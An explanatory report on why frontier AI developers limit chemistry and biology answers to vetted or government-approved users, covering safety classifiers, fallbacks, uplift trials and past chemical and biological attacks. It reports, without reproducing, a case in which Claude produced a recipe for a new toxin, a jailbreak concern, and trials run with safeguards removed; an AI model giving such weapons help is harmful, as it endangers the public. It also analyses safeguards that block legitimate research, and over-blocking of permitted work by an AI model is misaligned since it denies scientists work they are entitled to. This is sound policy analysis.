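# Chemical and biological misuse risk as the reason for limiting frontier AI answers to verified or government-approved users

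## What is restricted, for whom, and the argument for it

Some AI developers now offer certain chemistry and biology capabilities of their strongest models only to researchers whose identity and work they have checked. They say they do this because the same capabilities could help someone make a weapon. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programs, and the US government has been involved in one of them.

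Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses and blocks those in a restricted category. If a member of the public asks Fable 5 a toxicology research question about how a poison's structure relates to its effects in the body, the classifier flags it, and Claude Opus 5, a model less capable in biology, answers instead. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists toxicology, virology and molecular design among the subjects that trigger it. If a laboratory that has passed Anthropic's checks sends the same question, it gets the stronger model's answer through Claude Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable with looser filters for professional research. This arrangement still held in November 2026, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude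 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the newest versions of both models.

Fable and Mythos are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Because the same system answers toxicology questions, writes software and explains tax forms, Anthropic cannot keep the chemistry from the public by declining to sell a chemistry product. It has to restrict one subject inside a model that everyone uses, and the restriction will block some harmless requests (false positives). Anthropic therefore tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.

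### Three kinds of restriction

The term "restricted" AI covers at least three different arrangements, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

A developer can refuse certain requests regardless of who makes them, treating a professor the same as a stranger. The filters that Anthropic put on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 were close to this, blocking a narrow class of weapons-related information. Newer schemes keep some refusals of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, vetted life scientists get filters suited to professional research, while all other safeguards stay in place.

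A developer can also answer only verified users. Programmes that do this, usually called trusted access, give vetted people or organisations fewer restrictions than the public has. Anthropic loosens the filters for these users on a model that the public already uses with filters. OpenAI has gone further in one case and reserved a whole model for qualified organisations, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

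A government can also decide who may use a model. On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use*. The order covered foreigners inside the country as well as abroad. US law calls the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States a "deemed export". Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should block. The order restricted access to the entire model by citizenship, regardless of what the user wanted to ask.

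Real programmes can fall between these categories. Anthropic developed its life-sciences scheme and enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, starting with American organisations. The company did not say in its announcement who makes the final decision on an applicant, so it is hard to tell whether the company or the government approved the first users. The difference matters a good deal to a scientist who is turned down.

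### Why chemistry and biology

A general-purpose model could help wrongdoers in many fields, including fraud, but developers do not usually require credentials from people asking about accounting. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gave two reasons for singling out biology. First, a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker meant to hit, so the worst case is much larger than for weapons with local effects. Second, materials have become easier to get, because made-to-order DNA is cheaper, laboratory kits are standard, and common equipment is easy to buy. Scarce materials once offered protection even against people who knew how to use them. As that protection weakens, safety depends more on attackers lacking know-how, which a model can supply.

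A further reason is that much of biology and chemistry is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. To develop captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, they isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. An observer who didn't know who the captopril researchers were could have accurately described them as purifying a poison and studying how it harms the body.

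The examples show that peaceful and hostile work share steps, but not that the two look alike throughout. At some point on the way to a weapon, the work presumably stops resembling medicine. A filter is more likely to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones after that point, which may be why a narrow filter seemed adequate for earlier models.

Anthropic's first reason, the scale of possible harm, also fits chemistry less well than biology. That argument is about viruses, and a chemical weapon can kill a great many people but does not copy itself and spread as a virus does. Chemistry comes under the same rules mostly because its harmless and harmful tasks are so hard to tell apart. Anyone who thinks the restrictions are too broad might reasonably challenge the ones on chemistry first.

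Cybersecurity is the other field that Anthropic restricts. In September 2026 the company began letting anyone use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, while still withholding help with turning them into attacks. It found no similar line between safe and dangerous help in the life sciences, where research and development questions continued to go to the weaker Opus models.

### The argument in five premises

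Pieced together from what the companies have published, the case for answering only vetted users runs as follows.

1. The model gives help that is hard to get elsewhere.
2. That help removes a real obstacle to causing harm.
3. A filter cannot tell a good purpose from a bad one by reading the request.
4. Checking the user can.
5. The harm avoided outweighs the research lost.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If the help is easy to find elsewhere, or removes no real obstacle, the public should have the answers. If filters can detect a user's purpose, a good filter is enough and users don't need to be verified. If verification does not work, the developer must choose between refusing everyone and answering everyone. And if the lost research is worth more than the harm avoided, the restriction is a mistake even if the other premises are true.

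Besides these five, the case for government approval needs a reason to think that officials can judge users better than the company can. The obvious one is that officials may have intelligence about who is trying to build weapons. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that governments know things about threat actors' plans that it does not. That is a fair reason for officials to advise on applicants, but a weaker one for them to exclude whole nationalities.

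**Help that is hard to get elsewhere.** Testing whether a model provides such help means measuring uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other resources they could use. A high score on a biology exam cannot establish uplift, because it doesn't compare the model with those resources. Anthropic made a stronger claim about Fable 5, saying that it could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". It is easier to show that a model helps more than other resources do, and that is probably enough for the argument.

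The effect of a restriction then depends on what other resources a person has. In controlled trials that Anthropic described in 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet access, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the Claude group did better, which is evidence of what Claude adds to a search engine. But a person shut out of Fable today has Opus 5 and rival companies' public models as well as a search engine. They can also use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the developer cannot control later use, and biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. A trial that bears directly on restricting Fable would give the control group all of these. The choice of baseline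 matters in practice because developers strengthen their safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability set in advance.

Good advice from a model adds no risk if lack of advice was never the obstacle. A would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment, persistence and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Laboratory trials can test for tacit knowledge in a way that written plans cannot. Anthropic ran one in 2024, with eight participants and fairly basic protocols, and saw no sign of uplift. The participants with only the internet did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than many suppose. The same result could also mean that the model removed no obstacle, since beginners managed without it, but a trial of eight people is too small to settle the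 question.

The obstacle also depends on who is asking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company aimed its safeguards on 2025 models mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons, because those models were far from able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Its newer models can assist with complex research, so the company has widened the restrictions. Studies should also cover sophisticated users, because trials with novices provide little evidence about a trained team in a state laboratory, which may already know how to do the work and want it done faster.

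**Purpose and the request.** Evidence for this premise would be requests that informed readers cannot sort into honest and dishonest even when they try. At least one case is well documented. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz described a scientist who asked Claude in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, more harmful. Such work can lead to vaccines, but it can also produce a worse virus. Anthropic's investigators had far more information than one request, and they still could not tell whether the aim was a weapon. The company banned accounts linked to this and similar research, reasoning that missing a real plot could do too much harm.

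Filters can identify some harmless biology questions. In August 2026 Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, largely by retraining its classifier to allow everyday health questions and school-level biology. But on present evidence, a filter cannot distinguish between two research scientists who write the same sentence for different reasons. The restriction therefore has a firm basis only for professional work.

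**Checking the user.** OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants for a verifiable identity, an organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. OpenAI rightly claims only that these checks "help us distinguish" credible users from people without a legitimate scientific need.

The approach also has support from outside the companies that sell the models. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends verifying the users of powerful biological AI models, much as a bank verifies its customers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiers of access based on risk, but says its methods for verifying users need further development. Andrew Weber, who oversaw chemical and biological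 defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz that only trusted researchers should have AI tools this capable in biology.

None of this is evidence yet that checking users works. Showing that would require knowing how many dangerous applicants get in, how many honest ones are kept out, and how often someone misuses a colleague's approved account. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic was alarmed partly because it could tell that the work would take place at a military research institute, but this did not reveal what the research was for. An identity check establishes who someone is and where they work. A weapons scientist at a state institute may have a real doctorate and a real employer, and will pass any check that requires only those.

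**Harm avoided and research lost.** This premise is arithmetic with most of the numbers missing. Let Δp be the amount by which the restriction lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe, H the harm the catastrophe would do, and L the yearly cost of the research it prevents. The restriction is worth having if

Δp × H > L.

As an illustration, if the catastrophe would kill a million people, a restriction that lowers its yearly probability by one in a thousand would save a thousand lives a year on average. A reduction of one in a hundred thousand would save ten, and delaying a single medicine might cause more deaths than that. No experiment can distinguish these two cases. Anthropic places biological misuse among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and admits that its staff disagree about the size of the risk. It defended the broad filter on Fable 5 by pointing to how bad the worst case could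 be (H), which doesn't show how much the filter lowers the probability of that case (Δp).

The loss to scientists is easier to see. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins to bind to each of 12 targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. A biologist who uses Fable for such a task gets Opus instead. That is a real loss, but it is smaller than the stronger model's full value because Opus is also capable. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports results that the company obtained with Mythos and Opus models together. L is the difference in value between the two models, added up across the scientists who cannot get through the vetting.

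Most users would hardly notice the restrictions. At launch, Fable 5's filters fired in under 5 percent of sessions on average, counting every restricted subject, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But for a working biologist, the blocked requests may make up most of the day's work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can also cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Scientists outside the United States, whom Anthropic's programme did not at first cover, and anyone doing beneficial work without an institution to vouch for it are the most likely to go without access.

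## The threat scenarios: drugs, chemical weapons and pathogens

Whether a model's help removes a real obstacle depends on the user's goal and existing abilities. A lone beginner who wants to start an epidemic has almost none of what is needed, while a state weapons laboratory already has nearly all of it.

The threats differ mainly in how far the harm spreads. Illicit or toxic drugs are common and kill many people in total, but each batch harms only those who take it. Chemical agents and toxins (poisons that living things produce) are rare as weapons and do their damage near the place of release. Transmissible pathogens, germs that pass from person to person, are the rarest, but a single release could in principle reach the whole world.

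The people who might cause these harms include lone novices, small groups with some training, vetted insiders who work with dangerous material legitimately, and state programmes. They might want a model to find published information, troubleshoot a failed experiment, plan the order of steps and anticipate what could go wrong, or design a new molecule or organism.

Nobody has measured the obstacles for each pairing, so the entries below are judgements based mostly on past attacks and on what developers say they fear.

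| Harm | Actor | Main obstacle | Help feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit or toxic drugs | Lone novice | Supplies and basic chemical skill | Finding information |
| | Small trained group | Steady supplies, avoiding arrest | Troubleshooting |
| | Vetted insider | Oversight at work | Design of substances the law does not yet cover |
| | State programme | Very little | Very little |
| Chemical agents and toxins | Lone novice | Controlled materials, working without being poisoned | Finding information, troubleshooting |
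| | Small trained group | Making enough and delivering it | Troubleshooting, planning |
| | Vetted insider | Acting without colleagues noticing | Planning |
| | State programme | Escaping detection and blame | Design |
| Transmissible pathogens | Lone novice | Practical skill at nearly every stage | Troubleshooting |
| | Small trained group | Getting a dangerous strain, growing it, spreading it | Troubleshooting, planning |
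| | Vetted insider | Gaps outside their own specialty | Planning, design |
| | State programme | Making something new, and keeping it from its own people | Design |

A small trained group working with pathogens is probably the hardest scenario to dismiss, because its members know enough to act on good advice but have no institute full of colleagues to ask. Specialists disagree about whether to worry more about such groups or about states. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American national security practitioners, 25 of whom, mostly weapons specialists, answered an optional section on chemical and biological weapons. Some named small groups as the main threat, while others named state programmes, saying that only states have the scale to turn an agent into a weapon.

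### Illicit drugs

Of the three threats, drugs do by far the most damage today. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) reports that fentanyl and other synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 people in the United States in the year to September 2025, a fall of nearly 30 percent. If developers set their restrictions by current deaths, they would start with drugs.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans the illegal production of controlled substances in a general section on breaking the law, alongside prostitution and intellectual property infringement. Weapons have their own section, with detailed entries on chemical and biological agents. An earlier version of the policy put weapons and controlled substances under a single heading. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit both, as separate items in an unranked list. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules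 for how models should behave, is a better guide to the company's priorities. It lists the creation of biological or nuclear weapons among the "critical and high severity harms" that its models must never facilitate.

The difference is clearest in the thresholds at which a dangerous ability triggers stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, these thresholds cover the production of chemical and biological weapons but not illicit drugs. When Anthropic explained in August 2026 why it restricts Fable 5, it wrote about biological weapons and hostile states and did not mention the drug trade. Anthropic has therefore not given drug risk as its reason for verifying users, but the restriction still places a heavy burden on people who develop legal medicines.

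Putting weapons first is defensible, even though opioids kill so many people. In the inequality from the previous section, the harm H from drugs is enormous and certain, but a chatbot's answers probably do little to change it. Mexican criminal groups already make fentanyl in bulk. The U.S. Intelligence Community says they evade controls on ingredients by mislabelling shipments and buying unregulated chemicals. These are problems of supply and policing, and the groups presumably already know the chemistry. A model might help a newcomer to the trade, or someone looking for a harmful substance that no law yet covers. Either would be bad, but the harm would still grow gradually, with each new customer.

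Drugs and weapons sometimes overlap. *Bioweapon.AI*, an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts an April 2026 New York Times investigation into weapons that examined chat transcripts scientists had shared. In one transcript, Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin adapted from a cancer drug. A developer's weapons rules would cover a request like that even though the starting point was a medicine.

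### Three attacks and what the attackers knew

People outside government have rarely attacked with poisons or germs, so this debate relies heavily on a few cases. The attackers in three of the best-known cases had very different levels of knowledge.

In September and October 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, came down with salmonella poisoning. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) describes how health investigators linked most of the cases to ten restaurants and identified the salad bars as the main source. They found no food item, supplier or water source common to all ten. Only a later criminal investigation established that members of a religious commune, followers of the guru Rajneesh, had contaminated the food on purpose. They wanted to keep voters at home during a county election.

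According to *Bioweapon.AI*, a former nurse supervised the Rajneeshees' work, and basic medical training was enough because the group had picked a bacterium that is easy to grow. An AI model would have added little. The choice of bacterium also limited the damage to a local outbreak that put 45 people in hospital. The case best supports the modest claim that amateurs can cause a good deal of illness if they settle for a common germ.

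Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. In the early 1990s the cult repeatedly tried to spread anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, but as far as anyone knows, these attempts hurt no one.

In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek finds more than enough reasons for the failure. The cult probably never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium. If it had, it would likely have struggled to grow the strain, and its crude dispersal methods would have been inadequate. Its virologist had no practical experience with bacteria, which requires different skills. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

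The cult did better with chemical weapons than with biological ones, though its chemical efforts also failed several times. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed members of the cult, attributed the difference to the fact that growing bacteria takes skill learned through practice, while a trained chemist can "follow the recipe".

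Danzig's distinction matters for AI because a model can easily write out a recipe. If he is right, written information takes an attacker further in chemistry than in biology, although biology could do much more harm. The case for the chemistry restrictions is therefore stronger than the scale of a chemical attack alone would make it. In biology, the concern is a model that can diagnose a failed experiment and suggest what to change, as an experienced colleague would.

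Time was another obstacle for Aum. Danzig's team concluded, Fox News reported, that even a marginal group can succeed if it persists, because terrorists use the time for trial and error. But trial and error also exposes them to discovery. The Japanese police were remarkably slow to pursue Aum, yet their occasional interventions led it to shelve its weapons programmes several times. Good troubleshooting could shorten the time a group is exposed, but it would have done less about some of the cult's other problems, such as leaders who exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

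The anthrax letters of 2001 came from someone with much greater skill. The letters, sent to news organisations and members of the US Congress, killed five people and sickened 17. In 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI closed the case, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a government scientist, had acted alone. The Harvard National Security Journal (2010) reported that investigators had traced the anthrax to a batch Ivins had created and maintained.

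No court tested that finding. Ivins denied involvement and killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing an indictment, and his family and some friends still maintained his innocence when the case closed, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. The National Academy of Sciences later reviewed the scientific evidence and concluded that it could not, on its own, settle where the anthrax came from. The Justice Department replied that the FBI stood by its conclusion because it rested on the whole investigation, not just the laboratory work.

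If the FBI was right about who sent the anthrax letters, the attacker already had the expertise, the material and permission to handle it. A chatbot's refusal would not have hindered him, and he would have passed a check of his identity and employer. That is a problem for any scheme that relies on credentials. The case still supports the view that expertise matters, since the letters killed people with the same bacterium that Aum had failed to use.

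None of these attackers used a germ that spreads readily from person to person, so their record provides a fair amount of evidence about local attacks but very little about a contagious outbreak, the scenario developers fear most.

### State programmes

States have used disease on a scale that no terrorist group has approached. Imperial Japan's Unit 731, a military research unit, spread disease among Chinese civilians before and during the Second World War, and estimates of the deaths range from 30,000 to more than 500,000. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed between 25,000 and more than 60,000 people at its height. *Bioweapon.AI* gives these figures as evidence that governments will build such weapons when they see a use for them. The Soviet staffing also shows that a large programme once required a great deal of labour as well as knowledge.

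The 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment* is the U.S. intelligence agencies' main public statement on current threats. The agencies judge that adversary states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological programmes, partly because those states believe the United States and its allies have them. Most states with such programmes developed the weapons for tactical use, such as targeted killings and special military operations. Russia's intelligence services have used Novichok nerve agents in two assassination attempts since 2018, and its army has used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022. In recent years, some states have also pursued, kept or expanded larger battlefield capabilities.

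The agencies judge that China, North Korea and Russia probably already know how to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. Withholding textbook answers from these governments would achieve very little. A model could still help them work faster or make something new, and the agencies warn that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats" or to accidental releases.

Anthropic quotes that warning in defending the restrictions on Fable 5, and adds that access to frontier models could accelerate state programmes. This is plausible, but the agencies did not say it. The examples in their warning were synthetic biology, genome editing and similar techniques, not AI models. They discussed AI separately, and said only in general terms that it could aid the design of weapons.

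Another US government report, on compliance with arms treaties, went further, warning for the first time that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons, according to *Bioweapon.AI*. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic also saw the cases of possible misuse it disclosed in September 2026 as a sign of state-linked research rather than of imminent attacks.

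Vetting may not stop a state's scientists, because they have real credentials, and a state can also pay for other tools. But a state also has the staff and laboratories to make full use of a better design, so a state institute may gain more from an hour with a strong model than anyone else in the table.

### Is knowledge the obstacle?

Sceptics argue that developers are restricting the wrong thing. Rosenau (2001) made an early version of this argument in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, reasoning that because Aum failed despite having money, motivation and dedicated staff, a biological weapon that kills on a large scale must be much harder to make than the usual warnings imply. One specialist whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed applied the same reasoning to AI, calling the design of custom pathogens "neat and exciting and scary" but much less important than being able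 to grow, store and spread them.

Intent is also rare. Many scientists already have the skills to do serious harm, and hardly any have tried. People who do want to kill strangers tend to choose simpler methods. The U.S. Intelligence Community considers U.S.-based lone offenders the most likely terrorist attackers in the country, and its examples include the man who killed 15 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. He used tactics that the Islamic State group promotes and needed no scientific advice to carry them out.

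The essay *Bioweapon.AI* replies that each of Aum's technical failures was a gap in knowledge that more expertise could have filled, and notes that nobody stopped the cult's anthrax attack before it happened. It also describes two plots, in Minnesota in the 1990s and in Cologne in 2018, in which people without specialist training made the poison ricin and were stopped by police rather than by a lack of skill.

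The ricin cases are good evidence about toxins but weak evidence about epidemics, because ricin does not spread from person to person. The argument about Aum is more interesting, but "knowledge" in it covers tacit skill as well as facts. Bleek thinks the case shows how much that skill matters in biology, but warns that a later group may be less inept. Aum's history cannot show whether a conversation with a model could replace some of the hands-on laboratory practice.

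Part of the quarrel goes away once the stages of an attack are multiplied together. Take a group that already intends harm. Let k be its chance of acquiring the know-how, m its chance of getting the materials, and d its chance of delivering the weapon before anyone stops it. If each chance assumes success at the stage before, the chance of a successful attack is

P = k × m × d.

Suppose, for illustration, that k, m and d are each one in ten, so P is one in a thousand. If a model raises k to one in two, P becomes one in 200, five times as high, even though materials and delivery are as difficult as before. So even if the sceptics are right that those stages matter more, it doesn't follow that information is harmless. But if m or d is close to zero, P stays close to zero however much the model raises k, and controls on materials could keep it there.

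Aum's biological programme seems to have had almost no chance of success at several different steps. A manual that solved one problem would have left the cult stuck on the next. A capable model is more worrying because it might help with all of them. It might also lead to more attempts, since people who expect to fail may never start, but this is guesswork and would be very hard to observe.

In a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 70 percent of the 25 or so specialists who answered an optional section thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Bettelheim and Owens misreported this as a finding from more than 100 experts. The survey also found that 64 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI would worsen the dual-use problem in biology, against 41 percent for chemistry. The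 organisers recruited through professional networks and acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts expected that chance to rise substantially if language models reached certain scores on performance tests. These are forecasts, not observations, but they run against the view that knowledge hardly matters. If only materials and intent mattered, a model's test scores should not have changed the estimates much.

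## How much help models give: trials, tests and laboratory results

Researchers measure a model's help in three ways. In a knowledge test, they ask the model expert questions and score its answers. In a planning trial, people write out how they would carry out a harmful project, some with a model and some without, and specialists grade the plans. In a laboratory trial, people do the work at a lab bench.

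Developers can cheaply rerun a test on each new model, but the test doesn't involve people using the answers. Planning trials do, though a plan can score well and still fail in practice. Only a laboratory trial can show whether people can use the advice to produce a working result. These trials take so long that newer models have usually replaced the tested ones by the time the results appear.

### Test scores

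The best-known test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Virologists wrote its questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and test-takers get credit only if they identify every true one. Under this rule, guessing scores close to zero, and even specialists score low.

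*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, the best model in the original study, beat 94 percent of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet, but not AI or help from colleagues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives scores for newer models.

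| Who answered | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22% | Götting and colleagues |
| Novices with models from the first half of 2025 | 28% | Zhang and colleagues |
| OpenAI o3 | 44% | Götting and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | Anthropic |
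| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | Anthropic |

The comparison with experts is rough because each expert answered only questions matched to their own field, but the gap is too wide for that to account for it. The newest models score so far above the experts that differences of a few points between models are a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Opus 4.8 scored below the older Opus 4.7, and Mythos 5 scored a point below Mythos Preview, although outside testers from the consulting firm Deloitte judged Mythos 5 more capable.

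The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the test measures virology knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out a misuse project from start to finish. Of the 279 questions in the full version, 172 depend on images. Beam's developer ran only the text questions, so its score cannot be compared with those above.

A model's high score matters to beginners only if they can get the same answers from it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long computing task, either with models or without them. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5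 Pro and, for part of the study, Claude Opus 4.

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that they were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, which is a large gain but closer to three and a half times. On the virology test and a similar one about human pathogens, novices with models outscored experts without AI.

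The exception was a long virology task, on which novices scored 53 percent with models and 58 percent without them. Everyone who attempted it received the published paper describing its core method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' advantage. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks came from finding and explaining published work. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

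The novices also got less help than the models could give, scoring 25 percent on a molecular biology test with AI help, while a model answering alone scored 49 percent. A likely reason is that they didn't know when to trust an answer. The safeguards of the time do not seem to have been the cause, since about nine in ten participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. However, the written results came from only ten people, and all the work took place on a screen.

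### Plans on paper

The earliest planning trials found little evidence that chatbots help attackers. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND had small teams act as attackers and plan a biological attack over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. But with about a dozen teams, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

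In the same month, OpenAI published a bigger trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had the internet alone, and half also had GPT-4. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts scored the answers out of ten for accuracy. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. If the difference between the two groups is real, GPT-4 gave more help to the people with more expertise, a pattern testers of much newer models have also reported.

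Anthropic's 2025 trial of bioweapon planning with Claude Opus 4 gave a clearer result. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the participants were contractors from two staffing firms, in groups of eight to ten, and Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed rubric. Plans written with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those written without it. Based on the evidence in its *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would meaningfully help people with basic technical training, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

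Groups of eight to ten leave a wide margin of error, and a grader can judge only whether a plan looks sound. Few other companies had produced even this much. The Future of Life Institute compared seven AI developers and listed no human trial from the other six. (OpenAI's study with GPT-4 was by then well over a year old.)

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial of AI assistance. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques.

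Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI tools. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers registered their main measure of success, finishing all three core tasks, in advance so that they could not pick a more favourable one afterwards.

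Hardly anyone managed it. Four of the 77 people with models finished (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates is

(4/77) ÷ (5/76) ≈ 0.79.

By itself, this is very weak evidence that models made success about a fifth less likely, because one more success in the model group would have brought the two groups almost level.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true ratios that would fit the data reasonably well. If beginners with only the internet succeed 6.6 percent of the time, models would cut that rate to 1.6 percent at the low end of the interval and raise it to about 17 percent at the high end. The result is "not significant" because the interval includes a ratio of one, at which models make no difference. This is a much weaker finding than showing that models make no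 difference.

The trial could not rule out the effect it was designed to detect. Its designers had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would finish, a ratio of 2.15. Specialists and skilled forecasters surveyed in a companion study expected 12 and 27 percent, a ratio of 2.25. Both ratios lie inside the interval. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

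The result is evidence against a dramatic effect. These numbers would be very surprising if models had made beginners five times as likely to finish. The typical beginner also could not do the work with models of that generation, since 73 of the 77 people who had access to them failed to complete the core tasks.

The models look somewhat more helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It became significant when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions, but they made several such comparisons, and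 one could easily appear significant by chance.

The researchers then pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Gains like this might compound over a long project. If three independent steps each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would become about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. In the same analysis, however, the estimated gain across the three core tasks was only 1.32 times, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The models probably gave a modest benefit, but its size is still uncertain.

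One of the models in this trial was o3, which had outscored almost all the virologists on a written test. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners, unlike experts, often can't spot a wrong answer or tell what to ask next. In one task, participants with models requested materials sooner than the others but chose the right ones no more often, because the models frequently supplied incorrect DNA sequences. Two in five of those with models never showed one an image. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video conveys tacit knowledge better than text does. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

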